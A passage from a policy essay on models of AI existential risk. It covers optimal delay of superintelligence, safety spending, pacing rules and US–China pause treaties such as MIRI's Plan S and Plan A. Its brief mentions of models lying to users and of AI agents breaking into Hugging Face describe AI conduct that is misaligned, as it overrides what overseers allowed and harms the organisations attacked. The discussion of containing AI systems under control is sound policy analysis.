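Giving the future more weight can raise or lower the acceptable risk. With infinite consumption and γ at 2, it lowers Jones's figure from 7.1 to 3.1 percent if lifespans stay the same, but raises it from 30 to 91 percent if the death rate halves. The second result depends on counting a larger population as a gain. In Jones's simplest example, doubling everyone's lifespan doubles the number of people alive, which would make up for a 50 percent chance that nobody is left. Jones also treats a one-in-ten chance of extinction as no worse than the certain death of a tenth of the population, and acknowledges that many people would disagree. Those who consider extinction worse should accept less risk than the table shows.

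These cutoffs apply to an AI whose risk is fixed. Jones leaves out safety research, and notes that it may be best to delay the AI until the risk can't fall any further. *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’* (Houlden, 2024) extends the model to include pauses. The first results contained a coding error, and the corrected version, from August 2025, finds that a pause is best in some cases.

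Jones's exchange rate between life and consumption, v, also gives a rough break-even point for a delay. If AI would raise growth from 2 to 10 percent, waiting a year would leave people about 8 percent poorer at every later date. With v at 6, the delay is worthwhile if it lowers the chance of extinction by more than 0.08 / 6, or about 1.3 percentage points. If AI would also lengthen lives, the reduction would have to be larger.

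### How much to spend

Society can also spend money on safety. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, notes that US policymakers value a life at roughly $10 million. At that value, avoiding a 1 percent risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, which is more than annual GDP per person. Spread over 20 years, that comes to about 5 percent of GDP a year. For comparison, Jones estimates that the United States gave up about 4 percent of GDP during the Covid-19 pandemic to address a mortality risk of roughly 0.3 percent.

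Spending 5 percent of GDP would be justified if the money removed the whole risk, and about 1 percent if it removed only a fifth. In most of the cases Jones models, spending at least 1 percent a year is worthwhile even if future generations count for nothing. Shulman and Thornley, in *Longtermism’s Limited Role*, likewise conclude from standard cost-benefit analysis that governments should spend much more on preventing catastrophes. They think democratic governments cannot base such a policy on the interests of future generations, because that argument would also justify extreme sacrifices by people alive today.

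### Bostrom's waiting times

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), the philosopher Nick Bostrom compares developing superintelligence to risky surgery for a disease that will otherwise kill the patient. The disease stands for ordinary mortality, most of which Bostrom hopes superintelligence could prevent. The paper deliberately considers only the interests of people who already exist.

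Bostrom assumes that the average person has 40 years left to live. After a successful launch, everyone would have the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old for good, and could expect to live another 1,400 years. If the only choice is between launching now and never launching, launching gives people more expected years whenever

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40,

where x is the chance that it kills everyone. That holds for any x below 97 percent. If superintelligence added only 20 years to people's lives, the limit would be 33 percent.

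Waiting is a third choice. Let m₀ be the yearly death rate today (1/40, or 2.5 percent), m₁ the rate after a successful launch (1/1,400), and r the fraction of the remaining AI risk that safety research removes each year. Maximising expected years of life gives a level of risk, P*, at which to launch:

P* = (m₀ − m₁) / (m₀ + s), where s = −ln(1 − r).

If safety research removes 10 percent of the risk each year, s is 0.105 and P* is 18.6 percent. At that level of risk, another year of research would lower the risk by slightly less than two percentage points. But 2.5 percent of people would die during the year, and about four fifths of them would have survived the launch, so waiting would lose about as many lives as it saved. A society that started with a 20 percent risk would therefore wait only eight months and then launch with an 18.6 percent chance that everyone dies.

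The main table in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* gives the best delay for many combinations, including these:

| Risk removed each year | Initial risk 1% | 5% | 20% | 50% | 80% | 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | Never launch |
| 1% | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | 14.3 years | 35.5 years |
| 10% | Launch now | Launch now | 8.1 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years | 15.9 years |
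| 50% | Launch now | 6.8 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years | 4.9 years |
| 90% | Launch now | 8.2 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years | 2.0 years |

A higher initial risk never shortens the best delay, but faster safety research can. At 50 percent initial risk, the best delay is zero if research removes 1 percent of the risk a year, 9.4 years if it removes 10 percent, and 1.7 years if it removes 90 percent. Waiting isn't worthwhile when research is slow because it removes too little risk, while a short delay is enough when research is very fast because most of the risk is soon gone.

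Some of these results are sensitive to how much people value the future and how good life after superintelligence would be. If people value each further year 3 percent less than the one before, the centuries that superintelligence might add count for much less. At 50 percent initial risk with 1 percent safety progress, the best choice then changes from launching immediately to waiting 29 years. With no safety progress, it changes to never launching. If life after superintelligence is also twice as good as life now, launching immediately is again the best choice in both cases.

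Bostrom also drops the assumption of steady progress. Researchers may learn fastest just after a dangerous system exists, because they can study it directly. In one example, research removes risk at a rate of 70 percent a year for the first 0.3 years, 25 percent a year for the next year, and 5 percent or less after that. With an initial risk of 20 or 50 percent, the best pause lasts 1.3 years, until the fast progress ends. Bostrom's advice is to reach the new capability quickly, then pause briefly before full deployment, which he calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth." In many cases, the best policy in the model is to speed up development to reach that capability sooner.

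A fixed pause is worse than one that responds to evidence. When Bostrom adds safety tests to his model, the average launch in one scenario comes about two years earlier because the tests turn out well often enough. In another scenario, it comes more than a year later.

### Who counts

The strongest objections concern whose interests the model includes. One reader on LessWrong pointed out that besides long, healthy lives, existing people also want their children to be happy and the world not to end. Another argued that, by the same reasoning, earlier generations should have gambled everything on a tiny chance of immortality, and that humanity might then have died out. Häggström, in *full speed ahead*, reads the paper as an argument for speeding up AI and calls that position abhorrent in present circumstances.

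Bostrom replied on LessWrong that the paper examines one part of a more complex ethical view and does not defend that part as the whole view. On children, he noted that people also love their parents, who have less time to wait. That is a fair answer about family ties, but it doesn't cover people not yet born, who have no interest in an early launch that would justify risking their existence.

Adding them makes the best delay much longer. In a 2021 post, *A Simple Model of AGI Deployment Risk*, Damon Binder compares the risk from launching AI with the risk that something else destroys civilisation first. The same formula applies here if m₀ is the yearly chance of such a disaster and a successful launch removes that chance. With Carlsmith's rough figure of 0.1 percent a year, a 20 percent initial risk and 10 percent yearly progress, P* falls from 18.6 to 0.9 percent, and the best delay grows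 from eight months to 29 years.

Few people would care only about the survival of civilisation or only about people alive today, and 29 years of steady progress is a generous assumption. Binder was surprised at how easily a risk of a few percent could be a rational gamble for humanity. Even so, the choice of who counts changes the answer more than most of the adjustments Bostrom tests. A government that quoted the eight-month figure without stating who it counts would leave out the most important part of the calculation.

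### State and step hazard

Bostrom's main model treats AI as a single launch. The economist Li Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, instead follows a developer through a period of rapid progress in which each stronger AI model brings new danger. The period starts when AI fully automates software engineering and ends when AI outperforms top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. At full speed, the period lasts 18 months.

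Gan divides the danger in two. State hazard comes from having a model of a given capability in use, and it accumulates for every month the model runs. Step hazard comes from advancing to a stronger model whose properties nobody yet knows. It depends on how far capability rises, however long the rise takes. The total hazard per month is

λ = (h + k × f) × e^(−S).

Here h is the state hazard per month, k is the step hazard for each unit of capability gained, f is the number of units gained per month, and S is the stock of safety knowledge. Each addition of ln 2, or about 0.69, to S halves the hazard.

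Slowing down does not by itself make development safer. Suppose, for illustration, that a stage of development has a state hazard of 1 percent a month and a total step hazard of 6 percent. Completing it in six months gives a cumulative hazard of 0.06 + 0.06 = 0.12, or an 11 percent chance of catastrophe. Taking twelve months gives 0.12 + 0.06 = 0.18, or 16 percent. The slower schedule reduces the risk only if researchers use the extra six months to cut that cumulative hazard by more than a third, to below 0.12.

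A short pause, after which the developer continues along the same path, therefore lowers the cumulative hazard by about

m × A − w

for each month it lasts. In this formula m is the safety knowledge gained per month, A is the hazard still ahead, and w is the monthly hazard of standing still. At the start of Gan's scenario this is 0.086 × 1.386 − 0.002, or about 0.117, so a one-month pause lowers the probability of catastrophe from 75 to about 72 percent. Late in the period w is high and little of the hazard remains ahead. With safety research at its usual share of computing power, a pause stops paying just before the end of month 16. If safety research achieves nothing, m is zero and this kind of pause only adds danger.

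### Can a developer promise both safety and speed?

Gan then asks whether a regulator can guarantee both a risk ceiling and a deadline. The ceiling is 4.92 percent a month for the whole industry, or about 1.6 percent for each of three companies. The deadline allows each stage of development to come at most 12 months late, because a longer delay could let a rival take the lead.

The most capable model makes this difficult. Without any safety knowledge, its state hazard would be 2.82 a month, enough to make a catastrophe about 94 percent likely within a month. That is about 57 times the ceiling. The minimum amount of safety research follows in four steps:

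1. Cutting the hazard by a factor of 57 takes about 5.8 halvings, because 2^5.8 ≈ 57.
2. If the developer puts all its computing power into safety research, one halving takes 2.9 months.
3. All 5.8 halvings therefore take about 17.2 months.
4. Development may last at most 18 + 12 = 30 months, so safety research must be at least 17.2 / 30 ≈ 0.57 times as productive as Gan assumes.

If the regulator cannot rule out a lower productivity, no rule can guarantee both promises. Even a productivity of 0.57 may not be enough, because the calculation puts all computing power into safety research for the full 30 months and leaves none for building the models.

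Gan's solution is for the developer to stop improving its models for a year and devote all its computing power to safety research. Its computing power quadruples during that year, so it can then follow the original 18-month development path with 12.5 percent of its computing power instead of 50 percent. The other 87.5 percent still goes to safety research. Every stage comes exactly 12 months late, which meets the deadline.

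This policy also stays within the ceiling if safety research is at least 0.69 times as productive as assumed. The policy needs more than 0.57 mainly because advancing to the last model adds as much hazard as running it, and offsetting that added hazard takes one more halving. Gan does not know whether any policy would work between 0.57 and 0.69.

At a productivity of 0.69, the probability of catastrophe over the whole period is 8 percent, compared with 75 percent at full speed. This comparison slightly understates the gain, because the 75 percent assumes the higher, fitted productivity. Over five years, customers lose 13 percent of the value they would have received from the developer's models. They receive nothing until month 30, because the policy leaves no computing power to serve them before then. The five-year loss looks small only because AI services become much more valuable later.

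Better evidence would reduce how much customers lose under the promises. If a regulator could rule out productivity below the assumed level, the version of the policy with the smallest loss would need only 7.5 months of learning, and customers would lose 4.1 percent of five-year value. The risk would remain at about 8 percent.

The ceiling itself guarantees much less safety than these results suggest. A developer that stayed at the ceiling for 30 months would create a 77 percent chance of catastrophe, slightly more than at full speed. The learn-first policy does much better because its hazard stays far below the ceiling for most of the period. A regulator worried about total risk should therefore also limit cumulative hazard.

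### Judgements in place of measurements

The inputs to these results are judgements. Gan takes most of them from an example by the AI Futures Project, including the 18 months, the 75 percent, the three companies and the year a rival would need to catch up. Gan also derives the productivity of safety research from the project's guess that strict rules based on safety cases would lower the risk from 75 to 40 percent. Gan treats those rules as a 12-month pause and calculates that, to produce this reduction, a month of research at its usual share would have to remove 8.3 percent of all later hazard, a rate nobody has measured.

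Many people would assume a lower risk. Gan cites surveys in which AI researchers gave medians of 5 to 10 percent. If full-speed risk is 10 percent and the regulator lowers the ceiling in proportion, the required productivity stays at 0.57 and 0.69. But a regulator might reasonably keep the original ceiling. The final model would then be only about four times too hazardous, and correcting that would take about two halvings, or six months of all-out research. The minimum productivity would fall to about 0.2. People who consider the danger moderate should therefore find the two promises much easier to combine.

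Slower AI progress changes the loss to customers more than the feasibility. If the full-speed period lasts 36 months, the two productivity figures fall to 0.50 and 0.59, but that loss rises from 13 to 43 percent because customers go without service until month 48.

### When safety research is weak

Gan also compares six pacing rules under different assumptions about safety research. The table shows by how many percentage points each rule changes the probability of catastrophe, which is 75 percent at full speed. Gan adjusts every rule except the last to delay development by a year.

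| Rule | Productivity as assumed | A quarter as productive | Productivity triples by the end | Half of the knowledge carries over |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum computing shares for customers and safety | −58.6 | −15.3 | −63.2 | −47.2 |
| Pause, with research computing moved to safety | −54.8 | −20.8 | −55.3 | −41.9 |
| Pause, with all computing used for customers | −12.3 | −6.4 | −13.4 | −9.5 |
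| Risk ceiling that slows development when it binds | −10.5 | +24.5 | −65.0 | +1.9 |
| Lag before new models help with research | −6.8 | +12.1 | −18.9 | +0.1 |
| More computing for safety, taken from customers | −29.1 | −7.4 | −35.9 | −21.3 |

The risk falls in every column under rules that move computing power into safety research early. The ceiling and the lag cause most of their delay late in the period, when the models in use are already dangerous. If research is weak, the extra months add more risk than the new knowledge removes. The last rule lowers the risk by 29 points without delaying development, which suggests that a government unsure about a pause could start with that rule.

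Weak research also makes the delay under a ceiling much longer. If research is half as productive as the regulator assumed and the ceiling stays the same, the delay grows from 12 months to 25. If it is a quarter as productive, the delay grows to 52 months. Fixed computing shares have the opposite weakness, because development stays on schedule however dangerous the models are. A regulator choosing between the two has to decide whether it could better tolerate a late model or a dangerous one.

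If safety research achieves nothing, minimum computing shares raise the risk by 5.4 points and the lag raises it by 16.8. A one-year pause at the start still lowers it by 4.7 points, because the first model is fairly safe to leave running and the developer later has extra computing power to get through the most dangerous stages faster. This result assumes that faster progress doesn't make each step more dangerous. Critics of pauses fear that a sudden rush would be harder to control, and in that case even the early pause could increase the risk.

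### Pause now or later?

Gan and Bostrom reach different conclusions about when to pause because they make different assumptions about research. Gan finds it best to pause at the start if research productivity is constant and all knowledge carries over to later models. Bostrom would wait until the dangerous system exists, because he assumes that safety research speeds up sharply once people can study the real system.

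Gan tests a milder version of that assumption by comparing start dates for a 12-month pause in which the computing power for capability research goes to safety:

| Safety research | Best start | Risk after a pause at the best start |
|---|---|---|
| Constant productivity, all knowledge carries over | Month 0 | 15 percent |
| Productivity triples, all knowledge carries over | Month 0 | 15 percent |
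| Constant productivity, half carries over | Month 2.1 | 31 percent |
| Productivity triples, half carries over | Month 9.2 | 27 percent |

A tripling of productivity alone does not justify waiting, because knowledge gained early protects people from every later model. Losing half of that knowledge barely changes the best date for a pause. Only both together favour a much later pause, and even then an immediate one does almost as well, leaving a 30 percent risk instead of 27. Starting too late is worse than starting too early, because a pause can't undo a catastrophe or bring a developer back under a ceiling it has already broken.

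Losing knowledge that was expected to carry over does more to weaken the claim that the learn-first policy can provide both safety and speed. If half of that knowledge is lost, safety research must be 1.07 times as productive as assumed for the policy to provide both, so it fails to do so even if the original estimate was right.

When Amodei compared the models of 2023 to bacteria, he was in effect claiming that early safety knowledge carries over poorly to later models. Developers could test whether that is still true by applying a safety method developed on one model to its successor and measuring how much of the benefit remains. Such tests would help a regulator decide whether a year of research on today's models would protect people from the next ones, though they would not give the hazard rate.

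## What would a halt require if rivals might continue?

Jones and Bostrom calculate the value of a delay as if whoever decides to wait can make everyone wait. No company or government can do that alone. According to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), if the United States stopped by itself, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in about six months. If China stopped too but nobody enforced the halt elsewhere, the next developer would probably catch up within a couple of years. Those who judge the danger very high therefore want a treaty that covers every country.

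### The case for stopping

Scher and colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a US non-profit that wants governments to prevent superintelligence until someone knows how to build it safely. They argue that developers don't write an AI system's goals. Instead, training sets billions of numbers that nobody can read well enough to know how the system will act in an unfamiliar situation. Developers still cannot reliably stop jailbreaks or keep models from lying to users, which should be far easier than controlling a superintelligence. Developers can learn from those failures, but people might not survive a superintelligence's first failure. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, Barnett and Scher (2025) add misuse, war between great powers and permanent authoritarian rule to the dangers they expect by default.

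Scher and colleagues consider even a 10 percent chance of extinction unacceptable, and note that the nuclear industry guards against accidents hundreds of times less likely. But they also quote Amodei, who wants to keep building, as putting the chance of a civilisation-scale catastrophe at 10 to 25 percent. The two sides disagree more about what would lower the risk than about its size. Amodei thinks an extra year or two of work on current models could achieve a great deal. MIRI's staff expect the first AI systems able to do alignment research to be either too weak to solve the problem quickly or too dangerous to trust. They think a five-year halt might reduce the risk substantially but might not be enough, so they want a treaty that could last for decades.

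### Plan S: limits on chips and research

The AI Futures Project calls MIRI's draft treaty Plan S. The United States and China would lead it, and its main rule depends on how much computation goes into training a model:

| Operations used in training | Rule |
|---|---|
| Below 10²² | No approval needed |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ | Approval and monitoring |
| Above 10²⁴ | Ban |

The ban starts at a tenth of the training compute that triggers extra obligations under EU law. It would prohibit anyone from repeating the training of DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model that took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations, but people could keep using existing models.

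To enforce these limits, governments would require anyone with more computing power than 16 H100s to keep it in a monitored facility. Sixteen of these Nvidia chips cost about $500,000 in 2025. If each chip performs 10¹⁵ useful operations a second, 16 of them would reach the lower limit in about a week and the upper one in two years. Small owners could therefore evade the approval rule much more easily than the ban. Intelligence agencies would look for existing chips through sales records, electricity use, inspections and whistleblowers. Inspectors would at first need physical access to the chips, because methods for checking them remotely are still immature.

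Plan S would also ban research that makes general AI more capable. Otherwise, if algorithms became three times as efficient each year, as in the earlier example, a model that takes 10²⁵ operations today would fit under the upper limit in a little over two years. A single invention can also bring years of such gains at once. The transformer, the design behind current language models, reduced the computation needed by a factor of about seven. Only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for such research, and governments would monitor them through interviews, intelligence and whistleblower programmes. Work on narrow applications such as self-driving cars could continue.

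Carlsmith doubts that one country could verify that another was obeying a research ban, and finds the surveillance needed to do so with high confidence "extremely scary". Scher and colleagues accept some risk of authoritarian abuse, but reply that the present course could leave between one and ten people in control of superintelligence. That reply fits poorly with their main argument that nobody could control superintelligence.

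A country that broke the treaty would face sanctions first. Other members could then use whatever means they had to disrupt its project, which could start a war if that country had nuclear weapons. Governments would lift the halt only after alignment researchers had succeeded for years and agreed on methods that work for superintelligence.

Scher and colleagues acknowledge that "there is not yet political will" for the treaty, and suggest starting with transparency and confidence-building measures. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) had already offered a draft treaty, based partly on those for nuclear and chemical weapons. Waiting weakens the plan, because the same limit allows more dangerous models each year.

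### Plan A: a slower route to superintelligence

In July 2026 the AI Futures Project published a scenario in which the United States and China delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. AI Futures Project's *AI 2040 Plan A* presents it as a recommendation, not a prediction. One of the scenario's authors told Axios' *First look* (2026) that development should take "maybe a decade or so" instead of a single year. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), by a contributor to the project, and Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, describe the main steps:

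1. In 2029 the two countries agree to control all sales of AI chips together and to move existing chips into data centres that each side can audit.
2. From the early 2030s, companies train stronger models in those centres, under a capability ceiling that both governments raise at the same time.
3. In 2035 the countries pause at about the level of the best human experts. They confine the models to guarded data centres and use them to study alignment.
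4. In 2040, if that research has succeeded, development resumes.

Plan S would stop development before AI can automate its own research, while Plan A would build such systems and try to contain them. Once such a system exists, governments have to control what it does as well as what companies train, and MIRI wants to avoid that. But if people need strong AI to solve alignment, a halt under Plan S could need to outlast any treaty.

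Plan A estimates that auditors could find 98.5 percent of existing chips, and that a secret project using the rest would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage. By Carlsmith's figures, the computation needed for a given level of performance has recently halved about every eight months. At that rate, a secret project with 1 percent of a paused leader's computing power would need between six and seven halvings to catch up, which would take only about four and a half years. Carlsmith expects algorithms to improve more slowly during a pause, since fewer people would work on them with fewer chips, and Plan A depends on that slowdown.

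The deal could also collapse. Astral Codex Ten cites New START, a US–Russian nuclear treaty that Russia suspended in 2023 and that expired in 2026. If Plan A fell apart, the world would by then have far more chips, and *Plan A by AI 2040*, a critique on LessWrong, warns that the race would resume faster and more dangerously than if nobody had tried the plan. *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A*, by a co-author of the plan, puts the chance of a great future at 95 percent if governments carry out the plan well for ten years, but that estimate leaves out the political difficulty of getting them to do so. A Semafor columnist found the plan a bit like a fairy tale because brave political leaders are rare.

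### Pause first, or negotiate first?

On 1 December 2026 the AI Futures Project proposed a different order of events. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) argues that the United States should pause AI research and development as soon as possible, to buy time and to show China that it is serious, and then try hard to negotiate Plan A or Plan S. If the talks fail and China seems determined to race, Lifland argues that the United States should resume as slowly as it can without losing, while trying to slow China down.

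Amodei had written the day before that "stopping or pausing AI development is both infeasible and undesirable". As Lifland quotes the passage, Amodei gives three reasons: authoritarian states must not build AI first, AI has great benefits, and safe AI is possible. The first is an argument against a pause that China ignores, but not against a verified joint pause. The other two apply to any pause, and the main disagreement is over the third. Lifland thinks reducing the risk to a very low level would take many years of slower development, far longer than the American lead over China.

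Pausing first would test whether China is willing to stop, but it would put the United States in a weak bargaining position. China would gain from an agreement that halted development while China was behind. It would gain even more by prolonging the talks while American companies were paused. The United States could limit what China gains from delay by announcing an end date for its pause and extending the pause only if China stopped too.

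Carlsmith supports trying for international restraint, but thinks its advocates understate several drawbacks. A shared body that decided when development could resume would need to see each country's methods, so the leading country would have to assume that its secrets would reach its rival. Strong enforcement could also give one government or coalition too much power. Democracies could lose ground to authoritarian states that regulate less. Carlsmith still thinks a large coalition could probably prevent the most dangerous systems for at least a few years.

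Racing ahead also creates a security risk. Patell and Guest (2026) argue in *Demonstrating Restraint* that if rival states see American AI as a severe enough threat, they may take extreme action to stop its development, even if the system they fear is technically impossible. The United States could reduce that danger by showing that it would not use powerful AI to threaten rivals' survival.

### Conditional and unconditional pauses

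Amodei also writes that Anthropic would stop if it concluded that AI could not be built safely. That amounts to a conditional pause, but he doesn't specify what would trigger it. A well-defined conditional pause is an if-then commitment that ends when the developer shows it has dealt with the danger. An unconditional pause begins regardless of test results. Both Plan S and Lifland's proposal start unconditionally, although Plan S has conditions for ending the halt.

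In the 2023 debate about pausing, one AI researcher preferred a conditional pause. The researcher argued that developers would not have to give up anything they were already doing, researchers would have stronger models to study when the pause came, and evidence of danger would build support for it. The last prediction has held up fairly well, since several technology leaders backed a slower pace only after AI agents had attacked real organisations.

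Scher and colleagues reply that nobody can reliably predict when a model will become dangerous, so the limit should come early. Events in 2026 also support this view. Anthropic could not tell whether its models had crossed its own thresholds, and OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face before OpenAI had rated any model Critical. A conditional pause would have needed a much earlier trigger to prevent that attack.

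Rival governments would find a conditional pause especially hard to verify. Each would have to trust tests of the other's secret models, and each would have a reason to find its own models safe. Inspectors can check a limit on computation by counting chips and auditing how companies use them. A fixed limit is therefore better for a treaty, although a government that doubts the danger would more readily agree to a conditional pause. The governments could still agree now on inspections, which both kinds of pause would need.

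### When does a state prefer to pause?

A country's decision to race can depend on whether its rival is racing, though critics of a treaty often assume that each country will race whatever the other does. In Carlsmith's example, the chance of extinction is 50 percent if your country rushes to superintelligence alone, 60 percent if your rival does, and 10 percent if neither rushes. You have a reason to rush if your rival is rushing, but if your rival is holding back, rushing adds 40 percentage points of extinction risk, and winning may not be worth that.

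*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models when a state would switch between racing and pausing. Each of two states chooses one or the other. Winning safely is worth 1, and both states lose C in a catastrophe. The winner's advantage, W, runs from 0 to 1, and losing safely is worth 1 − W. A state that wins by racing causes a catastrophe 15 percent of the time, while a state that pauses and still wins always wins safely.

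Take two equally capable states, with W at 1 and the paper's moderate level of technological uncertainty. If both pause, each has a 50 percent chance of winning, worth 0.5. A state that races against a pausing rival raises its chance to about 68 percent, so its payoff is

0.68 × (0.85 − 0.15 × C) ≈ 0.58 − 0.10 × C.

Pausing is better once C is above about 0.76. If the rival is racing, a state prefers to pause only when C is above about 2.2. The table shows the payoffs at three costs:

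| Cost of catastrophe, C | If the rival pauses: pause / race | If the rival races: pause / race | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.50 / 0.53 | 0.27 / 0.35 | Race |
| 1.5 | 0.50 / 0.42 | 0.17 / 0.20 | Do what the rival does |
| 3 | 0.50 / 0.27 | 0.02 / −0.03 | Pause |

Roussel and colleagues call these situations Preemption, Trust and Safe Harmony. In Trust, both a joint race and a joint pause are stable, so diplomacy can determine which one occurs.

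When the states are unequal, a fourth situation can arise, Subversion, in which the leader pauses and the weaker state races. Suppose the leader would win 80 percent of the time if both made the same choice. By the same formulas, the leader pauses once C is above about 0.3, whatever its rival does, but the weaker state keeps racing until C reaches about 1.8. A large lead therefore makes it harder to persuade the weaker state to pause.

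These thresholds depend on the model's assumption that both states put the danger at 15 percent. At that estimate they look low, and a state that thought extinction was three times as bad as victory was good would pause even if its rival raced. If a state instead believes that racing carries only a 1 percent risk and brings the same gain in speed, the first threshold rises from 0.76 to about 25. Persuading governments that a catastrophe is likely enough may therefore matter more than persuading them that it would be terrible.

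Roussel and colleagues see signs that governments increasingly fear losing control, including polls, the 2023 Bletchley summit and the creation of national AI safety institutes. Most of that evidence predates 2025, and Trump was still calling the danger a "hoax" in September 2026. Their model also leaves out third countries, which they expect would make a pause harder to sustain.

### How long could an agreement last?

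Gan extends the earlier 18-month development scenario to two countries. The follower starts six months behind and gets 81 percent of its initial progress from the leader's ideas. If the leader halts, the follower has less and less to copy, so it needs 12 months to catch up instead of six. The chance of catastrophe depends on what happens after one country completes its development:

| Policy | Catastrophe if the first country to finish ends the danger from the other | Catastrophe if the other continues |
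|---|---|---|
| Both race | 80 percent | 99 percent |
| The leader pauses alone for 12 months | 29 percent | 94 percent |
| Both pause for 24 months | 6.7 percent | 79 percent |

In the first column, the winner might use its AI to stop the loser's project. Gan assumes this rather than deriving it, and without that assumption even the joint pause leaves a very high risk. A treaty would therefore have to cover how both countries finish development as well as how long they wait.

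A joint pause of 12 months lowers the risk from 80 percent to 27 percent, which is barely lower than if the leader paused alone. An agreement mainly helps by letting the leader pause for longer without the follower overtaking it.

Gan then asks how long both countries would want to keep the agreement. In an illustrative game, each country gets a payoff of 2.5 if both pause, 1.0 if both race, 3.2 if it secretly advances without a response, and 0.6 if it waits while the other advances. The length follows in four steps:

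1. A cheat who is caught in time ends up in an open race. Cheating stops paying when the chance of being caught, q, satisfies 3.2 − 2.2 × q ≤ 2.5, so q must be at least 32 percent.
2. If monitors detect cheating at a rate of m per month and the cheat needs w months to catch up, then q = 1 − e^(−m × w). Deterrence therefore requires m × w to be at least 0.383.
3. Each country gains 2.5 − 1.0 = 1.5 from cooperating, and monitoring costs it 27 × m. Neither will pay for a rate above 1.5 / 27, or about 0.0556.
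4. The time to catch up must therefore be at least 0.383 / 0.0556, or about 6.9 months.

A secret project by the follower would take 12 months if it began at the start of the pause. Computing power keeps doubling every six months during the pause, so a project that starts later moves faster. It would take 8.6 months if it began after one year and 5.7 months if it began after two. The agreement stops being worthwhile for both countries after month 18.9, before a 24-month pause is over.

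Halving the cost of monitoring would keep the agreement worthwhile for longer, until month 31.8, and requiring both countries to do the same safety research would extend it to month 25.5. Doubling the cost of monitoring would rule out an agreement from the start. A follower with as much computing power as the leader would also rule one out, because it could catch up in 4.4 months.

The figure of 18.9 months depends on the payoffs chosen for the game and is not a forecast. The game puts the risk of a race at 40 percent, half the figure in the simulation. With the simulation's risks, the leader would at first prefer to keep waiting rather than restart such a dangerous race, so its threat to respond would not be credible. The agreement would then be workable only between months 6.1 and 10.4. Even when deterrence works as planned, monitors would catch only 32 percent of cheats in time, so the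 treaty would depend heavily on both governments judging the payoffs correctly.

Plan A's five-year pause would need much better terms than those in Gan's basic example. It might have them, because a cheating country in Gan's example can secretly use its whole research programme, whereas Plan A's auditors would try to leave a cheating country only 1.5 percent of its chips for a secret project. A project that small would catch up more slowly and give the other country longer to respond.

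### How large is the American lead?

In *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, written for the research organisation Forethought, Parrack (2026) argues that America's advantage in computing power matters more than its lead over China in time, which is usually estimated at a few months. Parrack estimates that the US has about nine times as much AI computing power as China. Because several companies share it, a leading American company has only about 3.5 times as much as its Chinese counterpart. Parrack estimates that this would make the American company's research about 1.9 times as fast at equal capability.

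If the lead in months matters most, the United States can stop alone for six months, or perhaps a year if Gan is right about copying. If computing power matters more, the United States could slow down for longer and still recover. If it paused until it was six months behind, and its research then moved 1.9 times as fast as China's, it would gain 0.9 months on China every month and catch up in about seven months. That would be too late if China could use its temporary lead to do lasting damage.

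The computing advantage is a better argument for slow development than for a halt, because chips add to a research lead only while they are used for research. An American company could match its Chinese rival's research with a fraction of its own chips and use the rest for safety, security and customers. This approach depends on export controls continuing to work. Parrack adds that America's lead of some months is largely illusory while Chinese spies could steal American models, and wants companies to use the extra time to improve their security.

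Keeping the lead would not by itself make the United States safe. In Gan's simulation, the leader stays ahead with only 0.85 percent of its computing power in capability research, but the chance of catastrophe is still 72 percent, mostly because of the follower's models. Some pacing rules increase the risk while the follower races. A monthly risk ceiling raises the global risk from 80 to 97 percent, and a lag before new models help with research raises it to 87 percent, because both rules slow the leader late in the race and let the follower draw close with dangerous models. Using 5 percent of computing power for capability research and 25 percent for safety does better, but still leaves a 41 percent risk if the first country to finish ends the danger, and 86 percent if it doesn't.
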